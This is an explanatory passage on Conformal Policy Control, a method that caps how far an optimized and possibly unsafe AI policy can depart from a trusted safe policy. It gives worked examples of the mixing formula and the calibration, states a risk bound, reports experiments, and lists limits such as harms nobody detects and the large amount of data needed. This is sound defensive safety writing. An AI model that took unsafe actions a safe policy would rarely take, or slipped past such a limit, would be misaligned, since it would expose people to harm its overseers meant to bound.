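Engineers can also compare what a new system does with what a trusted one would do. A policy gives the probability of each action in each situation. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, start with a safe policy π₀ and an optimized policy π that may be unsafe. They argue that the new policy's actions are the only thing that changes if the world stays the same, and that the system can calculate exactly how their probabilities have changed. They combine the two policies as

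π_β(a | x) ∝ min(π(a | x), β π₀(a | x))

where a is an action, x is the situation and β limits how far the new policy can depart from the safe one. The symbol ∝ means that the results are rescaled to add up to 1.

Suppose the safe policy gives three actions probabilities of 70%, 29% and 1%, while the optimized policy gives them 10%, 30% and 60%. With β = 2, the formula limits the third action to 2% and leaves the other two at 10% and 30%. Rescaling these to sum to 100% gives about 24%, 71% and 5%, so the action the safe policy almost never takes falls from 60% to 5%.

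Quantilization also limits how much more likely an action can become, but its designers have to choose the limit. Prinster and colleagues choose their limit, β, using records of the safe policy's actions, which show whether each action violated a constraint. They weight each record according to how much more or less likely the new policy makes that action. They start with a small β and raise it until the estimated share of violations, including an allowance for the next, unseen action, would exceed the user's maximum, α.

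For example, suppose there are 99 recorded actions, 5 of them violations, and α is 10%. If every record has a weight of 1, and the next action counts as one more violation, the estimate is 6/100, or 6%. At a larger β, each violation might have a weight of 3 and each other record 0.9. If the allowance for the next action is also 3, the estimate is 18/102.6, or about 17.5%. This is above α, so the method keeps the smaller β.

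Prinster and colleagues prove that the expected loss on the next action is at most

α + max(α, B − α) · ε

where B is the largest possible loss and ε measures how much the chosen β could change if one record were different. With α = 0.1, B = 1 and ε = 0.05, the bound is 0.145. The theorem assumes exact weights, which are too expensive to compute, so the experiments use approximations that the proof doesn't strictly cover.

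In one experiment, a system chose which examples to learn from in three datasets, on robot arms, airfoils and healthcare use. The method kept violations of an artificial constraint to the target of 20% while the system's predictions improved. In another, a small language model designed sequences for a synthetic test that resembles the design of biological molecules. More than 80% of the sequences were soon infeasible without the method, which kept the rate within the chosen limit. Limits above 60% gave slightly better designs than no limit, probably because the system wasted fewer attempts. Violations in these tests did little harm, so a limit of 60% could be useful, but it would be unacceptable where a violation could poison someone.

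This approach depends much less on a representation than the other three do. Two screwdriver designs may have the same code in an autoencoder but very different probabilities under the safe policy. The limit applies even to harm nobody recorded. In the example with three actions, no action becomes more than about 4.8 times as likely as it is under the safe policy. If one in a million of the safe policy's actions in that situation involves an undetected poison, at most about five in a million of the new policy's actions do.

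The calibration depends on detecting violations. If nobody tests for the toxin, the records will contain no poisonings, and the method may set β too high.

Certifying that disasters are rare also requires a lot of data. With n records and B equal to 1, the allowance for the next action adds 1/(n + 1) to the estimate, even if the records contain no violations and all have equal weight. Engineers would therefore need at least 999,999 recorded actions to certify a risk of one in a million.

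The guarantee is an average over situations, so the risk can be high in one kind of situation even when the overall risk is low. It also depends on the mix of situations staying the same, which may not happen if the new policy's actions change which situations come next.

Finally, the method needs a safe policy to start from. Prinster and colleagues point out that any existing policy qualifies if its average risk is acceptable to the user. This requirement is easy to meet for a task that people or machines already do, such as making burritos from ordinary ingredients, but much harder for a task that nobody has yet done safely. If the safe policy almost never takes the actions the task requires, a strict limit keeps those actions rare, while a loose limit removes most of the protection.
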